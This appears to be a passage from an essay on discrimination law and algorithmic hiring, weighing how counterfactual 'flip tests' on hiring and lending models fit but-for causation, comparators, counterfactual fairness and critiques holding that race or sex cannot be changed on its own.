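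A tester with a stored model can fill in every cell of the table by running the model on each combination of characteristics. Jurors judging a human decision would have to infer every cell but one. Two characteristics with two values each take four runs, and five such characteristics take 32.

Bavli mostly pairs an unlawful factor with a lawful one, such as weak qualifications. For B, the second factor would be his record.

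| | B's own name | The other name |
|---|---|---|
| **B's own record** | 40, rejected | 44, rejected |
| **A record worth 18 points more** | 58, rejected | 62, shortlisted |

The name changes the outcome in the second row, so race counts as a cause. B could then claim damages, which current law denies him. Bavli would let courts reduce the damages to avoid a windfall. In one of his examples, a woman who performs poorly earns $16 an hour and a man who performs well earns $32. Men earn an average of $29 across strong and weak performers, and women earn $20, so a court could base her damages on the $9 difference rather than the full $16.

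The result for B depends on the choice of second row. If the tester had made his record worth 30 points more, he would have scored 70 or 74 and made the shortlist under either name. For almost any rejected applicant, some better record would leave them just below 60, so a tester who could choose any row could make race count as a cause of nearly every rejection. One of Bavli's illustrations suggests limiting that choice by assuming that the claimant was as well qualified as the person who succeeded. B's tester could give him the record of the weakest applicant on the shortlist, assuming that person lost no points for their name. If that person scored 61, B would score 57 with the same record and miss the shortlist because of his name. If that person scored 66, B would score 62 and make the shortlist.

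Bavli's standard also excludes cases in which a lawful reason had decided the outcome before the employer learned of the characteristic. If software rejects everyone without a driving licence before the model reads their names, race cannot have caused those rejections. B's employer would say that his weak record had also decided the outcome. B could reply that the model read his name and record together, so his name might have affected how it valued his experience. Bavli accepts a similar reply about human employers, whose opinion of an applicant's qualifications may depend on the applicant's sex. For a model, the tester can check whether the same experience adds fewer points under one name than under the other.

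The factorial standard is a proposal, and no court has to follow it. But a lawyer can use its table under existing law to show that race and sex both influenced D's rejection.

### Krishnamurthi's case against a single test

Krishnamurthi (2022) responds to Eyer's proposal to build discrimination law on but-for cause in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*. He shares her aim of making the law more effective, but argues that the simple but-for test covers both too little and too much.

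Krishnamurthi's example of the but-for test covering too little is an employer who dismisses anyone bisexual. The employer would have dismissed a bisexual man even if he had been a bisexual woman, so changing only his sex does not change the outcome. Yet it would be strange if *Bostock* protected gay employees but not bisexual ones. A court could extend the ruling by analogy, but Krishnamurthi points out that the result would then rest on the analogy rather than the but-for test. Bavli's table would not help either. If the second factor is whether the employee is attracted to both sexes or only to women, the employer dismisses everyone in the first group and no one in the second, whatever their sex.

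As an example of the but-for test covering too much, he imagines a white applicant who claims on an optional form to be Black, gets the job and loses it when the employer discovers the lie. If the applicant had been Black, there would have been no lie and no dismissal. Race is therefore a but-for cause of the dismissal, but few people would call this race discrimination. The motivating-factor test handles this case better, because the employer's reason was the lie. He is also concerned that the but-for test would condemn affirmative action. The motivating-factor test would do the same, since such programmes use race as a reason.

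Krishnamurthi rejects the search for one simple test, and he does not conclude that Title VII rests on the motivating-factor standard. He wants judges to weigh the statute's text, its purposes, past practice, the risk of absurd results and society's shared moral commitments. Under this approach, neither a flip nor its absence would settle a case. This avoids the odd results in his examples but leaves employers and applicants less certain about what a test result means.

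### Whose motive it is

Brennan wrote in *Price Waterhouse* that gender plays a motivating part in a decision if an employer, asked for its reasons at that moment and answering truthfully, would include that the applicant was a woman. B's employer could truthfully answer that B scored below 60, without knowing that names affect the score. If a motive has to be a reason in somebody's mind, B may have no claim.

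The board members who decided Hopkins's case relied on comments from partners across the firm. Some of those comments reflected stereotypes, and the firm did nothing to disown them. Hopkins did not have to show that the board members held the stereotypes themselves. B can compare the model's score to one of the stereotyped comments. The comparison is imperfect because a person with a stereotype wrote each of those comments, and the trial judge found that the firm had consciously given effect to them. The comparison is strongest against an employer who learned of the four-point deduction from an audit and kept using the model.

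B can also rely on the wording of the 1991 amendment, which refers to factors that motivated a "practice" and doesn't specify whose motives count. He would argue that race motivates a scoring practice if it changes the scores. This reading would also address much of Bavli's complaint about vagueness, because race would have to make a measurable difference to the score, though not to the outcome. *Desert Palace* did not resolve the wider dispute over whether disparate treatment requires a human purpose.

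### How small an influence counts

A model that reads names may score almost any two names slightly differently, even when both suggest the same race. If every difference counts, nearly every rejected applicant has a claim. O'Connor saw a similar danger with human employers. She wrote that race and sex always "play a role" in the harmless sense that people notice them, and that a remark about "a lady candidate" would not prove discrimination. She therefore wanted to require that the trait be a substantial factor in the decision. Congress omitted the word "substantial" in 1991, so an employer cannot simply rely on her test, but a court could still decide that a trait that shifted a score by a hundredth of a point did not motivate the decision.

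One way to judge the size of a shift is to count the outcomes it would change. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a four-point deduction keeps four in every 100 applicants who receive it off the shortlist, while a deduction of 0.01 keeps off one in 10,000. B is not one of the four, but by this measure the deduction he received regularly decides other people's applications. In Britain, the same calculation could serve as evidence of the significant influence that courts require, though B would still have to explain how four points significantly influenced his rejection when he fell 16 points short.

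## The view that a flip supplies one comparator among several

Many discrimination claims depend on a comparator, a real or hypothetical person who resembles the claimant in the relevant respects but lacks the protected characteristic. If the employer treated that person better, it has to explain why. If the renamed A is only one comparator among several, the flip's value as evidence depends on whether a comparator has to be a real person and how closely it must resemble A.

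### The three steps of *McDonnell Douglas*

American courts took their usual order of proof from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). An aircraft manufacturer laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, who then joined a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics, it turned him down because of the protest.

The Supreme Court used Green's case to set out the three steps. The applicant presents initial evidence, called a "prima facie" case, the employer gives its reason, and the applicant then has a chance to show that the reason is a pretext. Green could make a prima facie case by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The Court thought that evidence that the company had kept or rehired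 white employees who had done something comparably serious against it would be especially relevant to showing pretext. Those employees would have been Green's comparators.

A could pass the first step if she had the basic qualifications for the job. Her employer would then say that she scored 57 and the cut-off was 60. The third step is awkward for her because that reason is true and the employer believed it. Courts usually look for a false or dishonest reason, and many accept a mistaken one that the employer honestly believed. The Supreme Court recently declined to hear *Huber v. Westar Foods*. Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* describes the issue in that case as whether courts demand too much of claimants who have to disprove an employer's reason. A would reply that her score is not a separate reason, because her name lowered it by four points.

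### How alike a comparator must be

American courts differ in how strict a comparison they require. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, set its standard in *Lewis v. Union City* (2019). Jacqueline Lewis, a Black police detective, had suffered a heart attack, and her doctor advised against the Taser shock that her department required in training. The department put her on unpaid leave and dismissed her within weeks. She pointed to two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and received 90 days to improve.

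The court held that a comparator must be "similarly situated in all material respects", and that the two men were not. The department had put them on leave years later, under a different policy and for different conditions. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Eleventh Circuit Clarifies "Similarly Situated" Standard for Discrimination* lists what the court will typically expect, including the same basic misconduct, the same employment policy, the same supervisor and a similar work history.

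The renamed A meets this standard better than any real applicant could, because she has the same record as A and the same model scores her against the same cut-off. But American courts normally expect a comparator to be someone the employer actually treated better, and the renamed A doesn't exist and the employer never received her application. A court could therefore admit the flip as evidence and still hold that A has no comparator.

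A plaintiff can lose a case for lack of a comparator who was treated better. Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling against a teacher who had not shown that his school treated teachers of other races better.

### Proof without a comparator

Lewis still reached a jury because her case went back to a smaller panel of the Eleventh Circuit, which ruled that she had assembled a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. This evidence can include suspicious timing, ambiguous remarks, generally better treatment of similar employees, and signs that the employer's reason is a pretext. In *Tynes v. Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023), the same court upheld a jury's verdict for a dismissed employee despite the employer's objection that her comparators were inadequate. The court explained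 that the three steps only help organize evidence, and that the real issue is whether the employer discriminated.

This route suits a flip because A doesn't have to persuade anyone that an edited application is a person. She could combine the flip with an audit showing lower scores for names like hers, or with a vendor's warning that the employer ignored. She could also add a real applicant, E, who is white, has a nearly identical record and scored 61. E's score shows how the employer treated a real person, but E's record will differ from A's in some way that the employer can point to. The renamed application has no such differences, so each comparator makes up for the other's weakness.

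### *Ames* and the future of the framework

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth prison agency, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and later her own post to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) unanimously rejected that requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Title VII protects individuals, so the standard of proof is the same for majority and minority groups. FindLaw (2025) says the ruling could lead to more claims by majority-group employees.

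A white applicant whose score rises from 57 to 61 under a name that suggests a Black applicant therefore has the same evidence as A and faces the same burden. The Court also repeated that the requirements of a prima facie case were "never intended to be rigid, mechanized, or ritualistic", and criticized the lower court for demanding particular types of evidence, such as statistics. A could argue by analogy that no court should insist on a real comparator. The analogy is imperfect because the rule in *Ames* applied only to majority-group claimants, while courts ask claimants of every group for comparators.

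The Supreme Court has not changed the three steps since. In *Ames* it assumed, without deciding, that they apply at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. Parker Poe's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to McDonnell Douglas Discrimination Claims Analysis* (2025) reports that the Court had already turned down one challenge in March 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas (2025), joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented from that refusal in *Ronald Hittle v. City of Stockton* and wrote that using the framework at summary judgment had caused "significant confusion".

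The Court declined more challenges to the framework in 2026. It refused one in January without comment, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026), and another in May, according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports that it turned away a third in October, from a Black career counsellor. Lawyers keep trying because opposition is growing, and Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* reports that some experts think the requests may be increasingly compelling. If the Court ever abandoned the framework, judges would probably just ask whether a reasonable jury could find discrimination. A might benefit, since she could offer her flip without calling her employer's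 reason a pretext.

### Hypothetical comparators in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British law does not require a real comparator. Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, a tribunal decides whether the employer treats the claimant less favourably than it "treats or would treat others". The word "would" allows the tribunal to compare the claimant with an imaginary person. Section 23 requires that there be "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two cases. Under the EU's equality directives, the comparison is similarly with how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice found direct discrimination even though there was no real victim, after a Belgian company's director said publicly that he would not hire immigrants.

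Tribunals usually have to infer the imaginary person's treatment from partial evidence. In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), a female chief inspector lost the task of appraising junior officers after complaints about how she did it. Two male chief inspectors kept the task, but nobody had complained about them, so the House of Lords held that they were not true comparators. Their treatment could still have helped a tribunal infer what would have happened to a man who had received the same complaints. She lost because there was too little other evidence to infer that he would have been treated better.

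A flip test replaces much of this inference with a measurement. If the cut-off alone decides who makes the shortlist, running A's application under another name comes very close to showing how the employer "would treat" a person of another race in her circumstances. A tribunal could accept this argument without a reported ruling that says so, but it is still an analogy from human decisions.

One altered application may not be enough evidence. Suppose a tester tries 20 names that suggest a white applicant, and A's score reaches 60 with 15 of them. This suggests that the employer would more likely than not have shortlisted a white applicant with her record. The tester should also try 20 other names that suggest A's own race. If her score reaches 60 with only three of those, race is the likely explanation. If it does so with 14, her low score is mainly due to something peculiar to her own name.

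The burden of proof also helps A more in Britain than in the United States, because section 136 shifts it to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination. In *Madarassy v Nomura International* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in race or sex plus a difference in treatment is not enough to shift the burden. An employer might prefer E to A for many reasons other than race or sex, but the renamed application rules out most of them. A clear flip would therefore probably shift the burden, and an employer that cannot explain its model would then struggle to discharge it.

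A still has to establish her facts first. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Black postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at Royal Mail, which did not call the people who had rejected him as witnesses. The UK Supreme Court held that he still had to prove facts that pointed to discrimination. If A cannot get access to the model, she may be in the same position.

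### Comparators who have lived a different life

In each of these comparisons, the comparator has A's record. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, question whether that is the right comparator. They imagine a university that grants tenure on publications alone. It rejects both Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, so comparing her with Mike defeats her claim of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academics has found that parenthood reduces women's output more than men's. If motherhood reduced her output by six papers, her comparator might be Vincent, who has 18 papers and received tenure.

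Mike is the comparator produced by an all-else-equal change, and Vincent is the one produced by a knock-on change. Álvarez and Ruggieri define the first kind using the distance d between two people's records, x and x′, excluding the protected characteristic. Someone whose protected characteristic differs is a comparator if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest distance that still counts as similar. If ε is zero, the records must match exactly. For the second kind, the distance also takes each person's protected characteristic into account, so a mother's 12 papers can count as equal to a man's 18.

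Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that every test, even one that holds everything else fixed, depends on someone deciding which differences matter. They do not claim that Vincent is the better choice.

### Counterfactual fairness and A's career gap

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner and his colleagues turned the knock-on comparison into a condition that a model can meet or fail. In slightly simplified notation, with S for the protected characteristic, a model is counterfactually fair if

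P(Ŷ(s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(s′) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every outcome y and every other value s′ of the characteristic. X is the person's record. Ŷ(s′) is the decision the model would make about the same person if the characteristic had been s′ and everything it influences had changed accordingly. The condition therefore requires that, given all we know about a person, each outcome is as likely in the altered world as in the real one. It uses probabilities because a record may not reveal everything about the person's background.

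Suppose A now complains of sex discrimination. She left university ten years ago and spent three of those years at home with her children. The model in this version ignores names and gives two points for each year worked, and she scores 57. An expert proposes a causal model with one equation:

years out of work = 2 × W + U

W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and U stands for everything else that affects time out of work, such as health. The calculation takes three steps:

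1. Infer the background factor. A was out of work for three years, so U = 3 − 2 = 1.
2. Change the characteristic by setting W to 0.
3. Recompute the rest. The male A would have been out of work for 0 + 1 = 1 year.

He would have worked two years longer than she did, which adds four points. A second expert, using different data, thinks being a woman adds only one year out of work. The same steps then give U = 2 and a man who took two years out.

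| Version of A | Years out of work | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own application | 3 | 57 | rejected |
| Man's name, all else equal | 3 | 57 | rejected |
| Knock-on change, first expert | 1 | 61 | shortlisted |
| Knock-on change, second expert | 2 | 59 | rejected |

The all-else-equal test finds no discrimination. The first expert's test shows a flip, so the model fails Kusner's condition, although it never uses A's sex. The second expert's test shows no flip, although the hiring model is the same in every test. An employer and a claimant could each hire an expert with a defensible equation and get opposite results.

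### Comparing A with her neighbours

A comparison with one altered person is also weak support for a claim. Situation testing compares groups instead. For each complainant, software searches past decisions for people with records similar to hers, selecting the same fixed number from her own group and from the other group. If the model rejected the people from her group much more often, the difference suggests discrimination against her, and a confidence interval shows how much of it could be due to chance.

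Ordinary situation testing builds both comparison groups around the complainant's own record. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) builds the second group around her knock-on twin. In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The paper's causal model gives her male twin a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The ordinary test compares her with men who earn about as much as she does, while the counterfactual test compares her with men who earn about as much as her twin.

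They tried both methods on synthetic and real datasets. Their method found more cases of possible discrimination at each group size they tried, and it found some even where the model was counterfactually fair. They also tested for two characteristics at once, and found that testing for sex and race separately missed discrimination against people at the intersection, such as applicant D.

A's case shows that a counterfactually fair decision can still look discriminatory. Under the second expert's equation, her male twin scores 59 and the model rejects them both. Suppose it rejected 40 of the 50 women with records closest to hers (80%) and 30 of the 50 men with records closest to her twin's (60%). The gap of 20 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 38 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The twin just missed the cut-off, but many men like him cleared it. The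 ordinary test would instead use the 50 men with records closest to A's own. If the model rejected 39 of them, the gap would be two points, well within the range of chance.

The larger number of cases does not show that the new method is more accurate, because nobody knows how many of the decisions were discriminatory, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no single causal model is the correct one. The method will also flag a model that uses a lawful criterion, such as salary, whenever men tend to do better on it. A bank may have a good reason to lend more readily to someone who earns 50,796 than to someone who earns 35,000, but the test does not account for that reason.

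### The comparator that existing law supports

Existing law supports the all-else-equal comparator for disparate treatment and direct discrimination. A man who took one year out of work is not "similarly situated in all material respects" to a woman who took three, and in Britain the two extra years would be a "material difference" if the employer lawfully values experience. *Bostock* also requires courts to change one thing at a time.

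In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men with children that age. The U.S. Supreme Court compared mothers with fathers rather than imagining how a mother's life would have gone if she had been a man. Similarly, A's comparator would be a father with a three-year gap. If the model took more points off for her gap than for his, she would have a claim.

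A court could leave the career gap out of the comparison if it were only another way of describing A's sex, as the pension age was in *James*. But men take career breaks too, so the gap would probably fail the British test, which requires exact correspondence with sex.

The knock-on comparator can also excuse a model that plainly discriminates. Suppose another model does take four points off A's score for her woman's name, and an expert calculates that a man with her background would probably not have earned her professional certificate, which is worth five points. Her knock-on twin scores 57 + 4 − 5 = 56, and the model rejects him too. Yet her own application would have scored 61 under a man's name, so an employer that relied on the twin would be counting A's certificate against her.

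A's complaint about her career gap fits disparate impact or indirect discrimination better. She would have to show that awarding points for years worked disadvantages women. In Britain she might not need an expert to show why women have longer gaps, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Dobson v North Cumbria* (2021) that tribunals must take account of women's greater responsibility for childcare. The first expert's twin could still help show that A herself lost a place because of the practice, though that would be a new use of existing rules. Some proposed fairness standards would go further and specify which of these influences a model may pass on.

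Maternity leave is an exception because British and EU law protect it without requiring a comparator. If one of A's three years out of work was maternity leave, she could object to losing two points for it even if the model treated a man's absence the same way. Restoring those points would bring her score to 59, still one point short.

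## The view that race or sex cannot be changed on its own

An all-else-equal test compares A with an applicant who has the same record but a different race. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that this description identifies a specific person. They argue that a tester who swaps A's name changes something other than her race, and that a court cannot tell from the result whether she suffered discrimination.

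The objection applies well beyond hiring models. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out that experiments on employers, several definitions of algorithmic fairness and American law all use a causal notion of discrimination, in which an outcome is discriminatory if race or sex caused it.

### Race as a treatment

The law professor and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) develops the objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. The sketch follows the logic of a drug trial, in which the make-up is the treatment, Murphy stays the same, and any change in how people behave towards him counts as the effect of race. Experiments that swap names on job applications have the same design.

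Kohler-Hausmann objects that the design reduces race to its outward signs. She does not rely on other critics' earlier objection that nobody can change a person's race, because make-up and names get round that practical difficulty. She holds, as most academics and judges say they do, that racial categories are not biological facts. In the United States, slavery, segregation, immigration law and exclusion from jobs and housing produced them and gave them their meaning. If race also affects how people interpret the rest of an applicant's record, no two applicants can differ only in race.

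Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), an essay on her argument, discusses why researchers compare Greg with Jamal and never Katie with Claire. If race were only a surface trait, an employer who preferred Greg to Jamal would be reacting irrationally to a name, just like one who preferred Katie to Claire. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of what those names mean in American society. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the two are equally qualified when their résumés match, since Jamal may have faced obstacles that Greg did not.

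Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes an act and judges it, as "cruel" does. Measuring a cause cannot supply the judgment, for which a court needs an account of what race is and a moral theory of what fair treatment requires in light of it.

A could answer that the employer's model takes in text and produces a number. The number is 57 under one name and 61 under the other, whatever race turns out to be. Many social scientists make a similar move and study the effect of perceived race. They write it as

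E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

where Y is the outcome, b and w mean that the decision-maker perceives the person as Black or white, x is everything else about the case, and E is the average over many cases.

The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply to this in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) by asking what belongs in x. Studies have found that distinctively Black names prompt beliefs about a person's class and criminal record. A researcher who holds perceived class fixed may be assuming that perceiving race involves no beliefs about class, which those studies contradict. A researcher who does not assume this but still holds class fixed is removing part of the effect of perceived race, and must think that acting on that part is not discrimination.

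Suppose three of the four points A lost are due to the class her name suggests. Changing her race gives her 61 and a place on the shortlist if those three points count as part of the effect of race, but 58 and another rejection if they do not. More data could make the three-point figure more precise, but could not settle whether to count those points. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend the assumptions about race and fairness behind empirical tests of discrimination, but do not reject the tests themselves.

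### Sex in a causal diagram

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that this objection also applies to the knock-on change, even though that change alters A's history along with her race or sex. They use the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and only 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

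A causal model of this case has two equations, with S for sex, D for department and A for admission:

D = f(S)
A = g(S, D)

To look for discrimination by admissions staff, an analyst holds D fixed, changes S in the second equation and checks whether A changes. This assumes that one equation can change without the other changing, a property called modularity.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think modularity fails for social categories, and they use religion to explain why. Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, as hydrogen is part of water, so an analyst would be wrong to draw a causal arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass, as if attendance were a separate effect. If modularity held, every Catholic could replace Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. They make the same argument about sex and mathematics. The expectation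 that men do mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. In a world without that expectation, sex would mean something else, and how admissions staff behaved there would be little evidence of whether they discriminate in this one.

They add that these meanings are why sex discrimination is a special wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind. The rejections would be the kind of discrimination the law addresses only if earlobes affected people's schooling, careers and standing.

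This argument is a problem for the two experts who disagreed about how much of A's career gap was due to her sex. If the expectation that mothers will look after children is part of what it means to be a woman, there may be no fact about how long A would have been out of work as a man, and better data would not end the dispute. According to the second part of Phenomenal World's essay (2019), methods that trace the effects of race along several paths face the same difficulty, because they still begin by switching race at the top of a causal diagram.

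The argument is weaker against an all-else-equal test. A tester who edits the sex field in a hiring model's input assumes only that the field can be changed without changing the others, not that sex can be separated from its social meaning. This modularity is doubtful for a society, but a program's inputs are designed to have it.

### Two ways to change Gerald Bostock's sex

In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (2022), the philosopher Robin Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the but-for test has no definite answer until someone specifies the alternative. Suppose you drop a glass and it shatters. Whether it would have shattered if you had not dropped it depends on what you would have done instead, such as holding it or throwing it at a wall. People usually agree on the alternative in conversation, but in discrimination cases they often don't, because they disagree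 about what discrimination is.

They illustrate this with *Bostock*. The employer in this table dismisses anyone who is gay.

| Employee | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Man attracted to men (Bostock) | dismissed |
| Woman attracted to men | keeps her job |
| Woman attracted to women | dismissed |

The majority described Bostock as attracted to men and compared him with the woman in the second row, so his sex made the difference. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, described him as attracted to his own sex and compared him with the woman in the third row, so his sex made no difference. Pamela Karlan, arguing for the employees, had steered the Court towards the first comparison with a hypothetical about two employees who had each just married a man called Bill. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman analyse her hypothetical in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*.

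Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say that "attracted to men" and "attracted to his own sex" describe the same fact about Bostock at different levels of detail. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither the idea of causation nor the text of Title VII favours either. The majority's argument about the woman who applies to be a mechanic persuades readers who already think employers should not enforce gender roles.

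They then consider an employer who bans religious symbols and dismisses a Christian for wearing a cross. If she were a Muslim wearing a cross, the cross would not be a symbol of her religion and she would keep her job, so her religion seems to be a but-for cause of the dismissal. If she were a Muslim wearing a headscarf, the employer would dismiss her too, so her religion seems not to be a but-for cause. Neither comparison can settle whether employers should be allowed to ban religious symbols.

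*Bostock* is binding, so American courts must use the majority's comparison for sexual orientation. The criticism matters more for cases the Court has not decided, and it applies even to a simple name swap. Suppose A scores 57 under her own name, 61 under the white applicant's name and 59 with no name at all. She would have made the shortlist under the white applicant's name but missed it with no name, so whether she lost her place because of her name depends on which comparison is used.

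The law sometimes specifies the comparison. In *Comcast*, the Supreme Court said that the words "as is enjoyed by white citizens" in section 1981 direct attention to what would have happened if the claimant had been white, so the relevant score under that statute is 61. Title VII does not specify a comparison in the same way, but its ban on treating A worse than a white applicant also points to 61.

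### Deciding first what the employer owed

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann think courts borrowed the but-for test from accident law but left out a step it depends on, which is first establishing what the defendant had a duty to do. Suppose a driver doing 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a child. He would still have hit her at 70, but at 25 he would have stopped in time. Courts use 25 for the comparison because he had a duty to drive no faster than that, and they are asking whether breaking that duty caused the injury.

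The two authors want discrimination cases to follow the same order. A court would first decide whether the employer's conduct was discriminatory, and then whether the claimant would have suffered the loss without that conduct. They suggest counting conduct as discriminatory if it acts on or reinforces either harmful social meanings attached to race or sex, such as stereotypes, or a group's lower social position. They do not offer this as a complete theory.

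Critics of this proposal can say that Congress already made the moral decision by listing race and sex in the statute, and that judges should apply the list without adding their own theories. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann respond that "discriminate" is itself a moral term, so judges must still decide what it covers. They also note that changing an employee's sex changes which bathroom the employer assigns, yet many people who accept the but-for test do not regard separate bathrooms as discrimination. If these people are right about bathrooms, they must be using some further standard to separate harmless differences in treatment from wrongful ones.

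### What a name carries

A more practical version of the objection, which needs no theory of race, is that a name carries several signals and the test cannot separate them. Morla and colleagues measured this for the 30 names in AgentFairBench by asking ten volunteers what each name suggested, with no profile attached. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also associated the Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and the white names in none. On a five-point familiarity scale, the Black names averaged 3.01 and the white names 3.95. The volunteers associated the Hispanic names with being born abroad in 95% of ratings, so Morla and colleagues do not interpret any result for those names as an effect of race.

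The researchers recruited only ten volunteers, a small and unrepresentative sample. But the associations that matter in a flip test are those the hiring model has learned. Morla and colleagues put similar questions to four language models. One associated 93% of the Black names with lower status and another associated none of them with it, so a tester cannot assume that a name has the same associations in every model. Asking a model about a name is only a rough check, because its answers may not reflect the associations that affect its scores.

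The employer might use these figures to argue that its model responded to class, which Title VII does not cover. A can answer that if the model associates her with poverty because of her race, it is applying a generalization about a racial group to an individual. *Manhart* did not allow an employer to do that with sex and life expectancy, even though the generalization was true. A can also cite *Bostock*, which accepts that "two causal factors may be in play". If race was a but-for cause, it does not help the employer that the name also conveyed class.

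But the model might give lower scores to any name that suggests poverty. If white names that suggest the same class as A's name also score 57, the model is responding to class, and A should consider a disparate impact claim instead.

The tester can also vary a signal other than the name, for example by replacing membership of a general engineers' society with membership of a Black engineers' society of similar standing. A name may also suggest class, and membership of the Black society may also suggest political views or an active career. If both changes lower the score, race is the most likely explanation, because it is what the two signals have in common.

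The tester should also have evidence that the chosen signals convey the intended race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case about traffic stops in North Carolina, in which an expert paid two observers to count, from parked cars, the drivers who looked Hispanic. In 2015, the judge excluded the study because the observers had followed no stated standard. An employer could similarly object to a tester who calls a name "Black" without checking how people or models interpret it.

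### Templates that state race

Some tests state a person's race directly in the text. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that this can distort the result. They inserted different races into template sentences, such as the neutral definition "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics," and had language models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The models misclassified sentences about white people as negative at unusually high rates.

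They doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people. English texts often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white, so writers use "Black president" but plain "president" for a white one. Linguists call this markedness. "White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and the models may make more mistakes with it. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

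The models were also small, and most are now old. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the work, found that the largest difference between racial groups in the rate of wrongly negative answers averaged 20.7 percentage points for one Llama 2 model and 2.0 points for a Llama 3 model. Larger and more recent models may be less affected.

The wording of a flip test can hide a difference in treatment as well as create one. Suppose a hiring model gives 61 points to an application that doesn't mention race, and 57 to the same application when it describes the applicant as Black. If the unfamiliar phrase "white applicant" also lowers the score to 57, a test that compares the two labels shows no difference. But real white applicants rarely describe themselves that way, so they get 61, while a Black applicant whose record mentions race, for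 instance through a scholarship, gets 57.

*Compared to What?* (2026) criticizes such tests for assuming that any difference in results between two versions of a text comes from the demographic attribute. It uses baselines to control for other effects of changing the text. Kohankhaki and colleagues prefer tests that don't insert race and instead use texts by or about people whose group is already known, for instance because they stated it.

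### Applicants who hardly exist

In tabular data, changing one field can produce a record of a very unusual person. In the United States, postcode is correlated with race because of segregation. Popoola and Sheppard (2025) warn in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that changing a loan applicant's race but keeping the postcode may produce someone "who may not exist statistically".

Their solution is to compare each applicant with a real person from the other group. Software searches past records for people with the same recorded credit outcome and picks the one whose finances, such as income, credit score and debts, are most similar. It can reject a match that is too distant. It does not match on postcode, because postcode is a close proxy for race.

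This comparison is more realistic, but the two people can differ in more than race. If the bank's model treats them differently, the cause could be race, postcode or a small difference in income. Choosing which features to match also depends on a view about what a bank may consider, and Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say every comparison needs this kind of prior judgment. Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that their matches show what would have happened to the same person with a different race.

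An unusual person can still be a reasonable comparator. Suppose a Black applicant lives in a district where 95% of residents are Black, and the bank's model would have approved her if her race had been recorded as white. The edited record describes someone like her few white neighbours. The model may predict their repayments badly because few such people were in its training data, but it would still have approved a white neighbour with her record, and she can complain about that. An application with the label "white applicant" added is a worse comparison because hardly any real applicant would submit one.

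Unrealistic edits matter more when a tester calculates a flip rate. If the tester changes the recorded race of 1,000 borrowers and most of the edited records describe rare combinations of traits, the share of decisions that flip is a poor guide to how the bank treats its usual customers.

### Which conclusions need a theory of race

A doesn't need a theory of race to show that the model gave her a lower score because of her name. To show that the model responded to the race her name suggests, she needs evidence about what the name signals. Experiments with other names and signals can provide that evidence.

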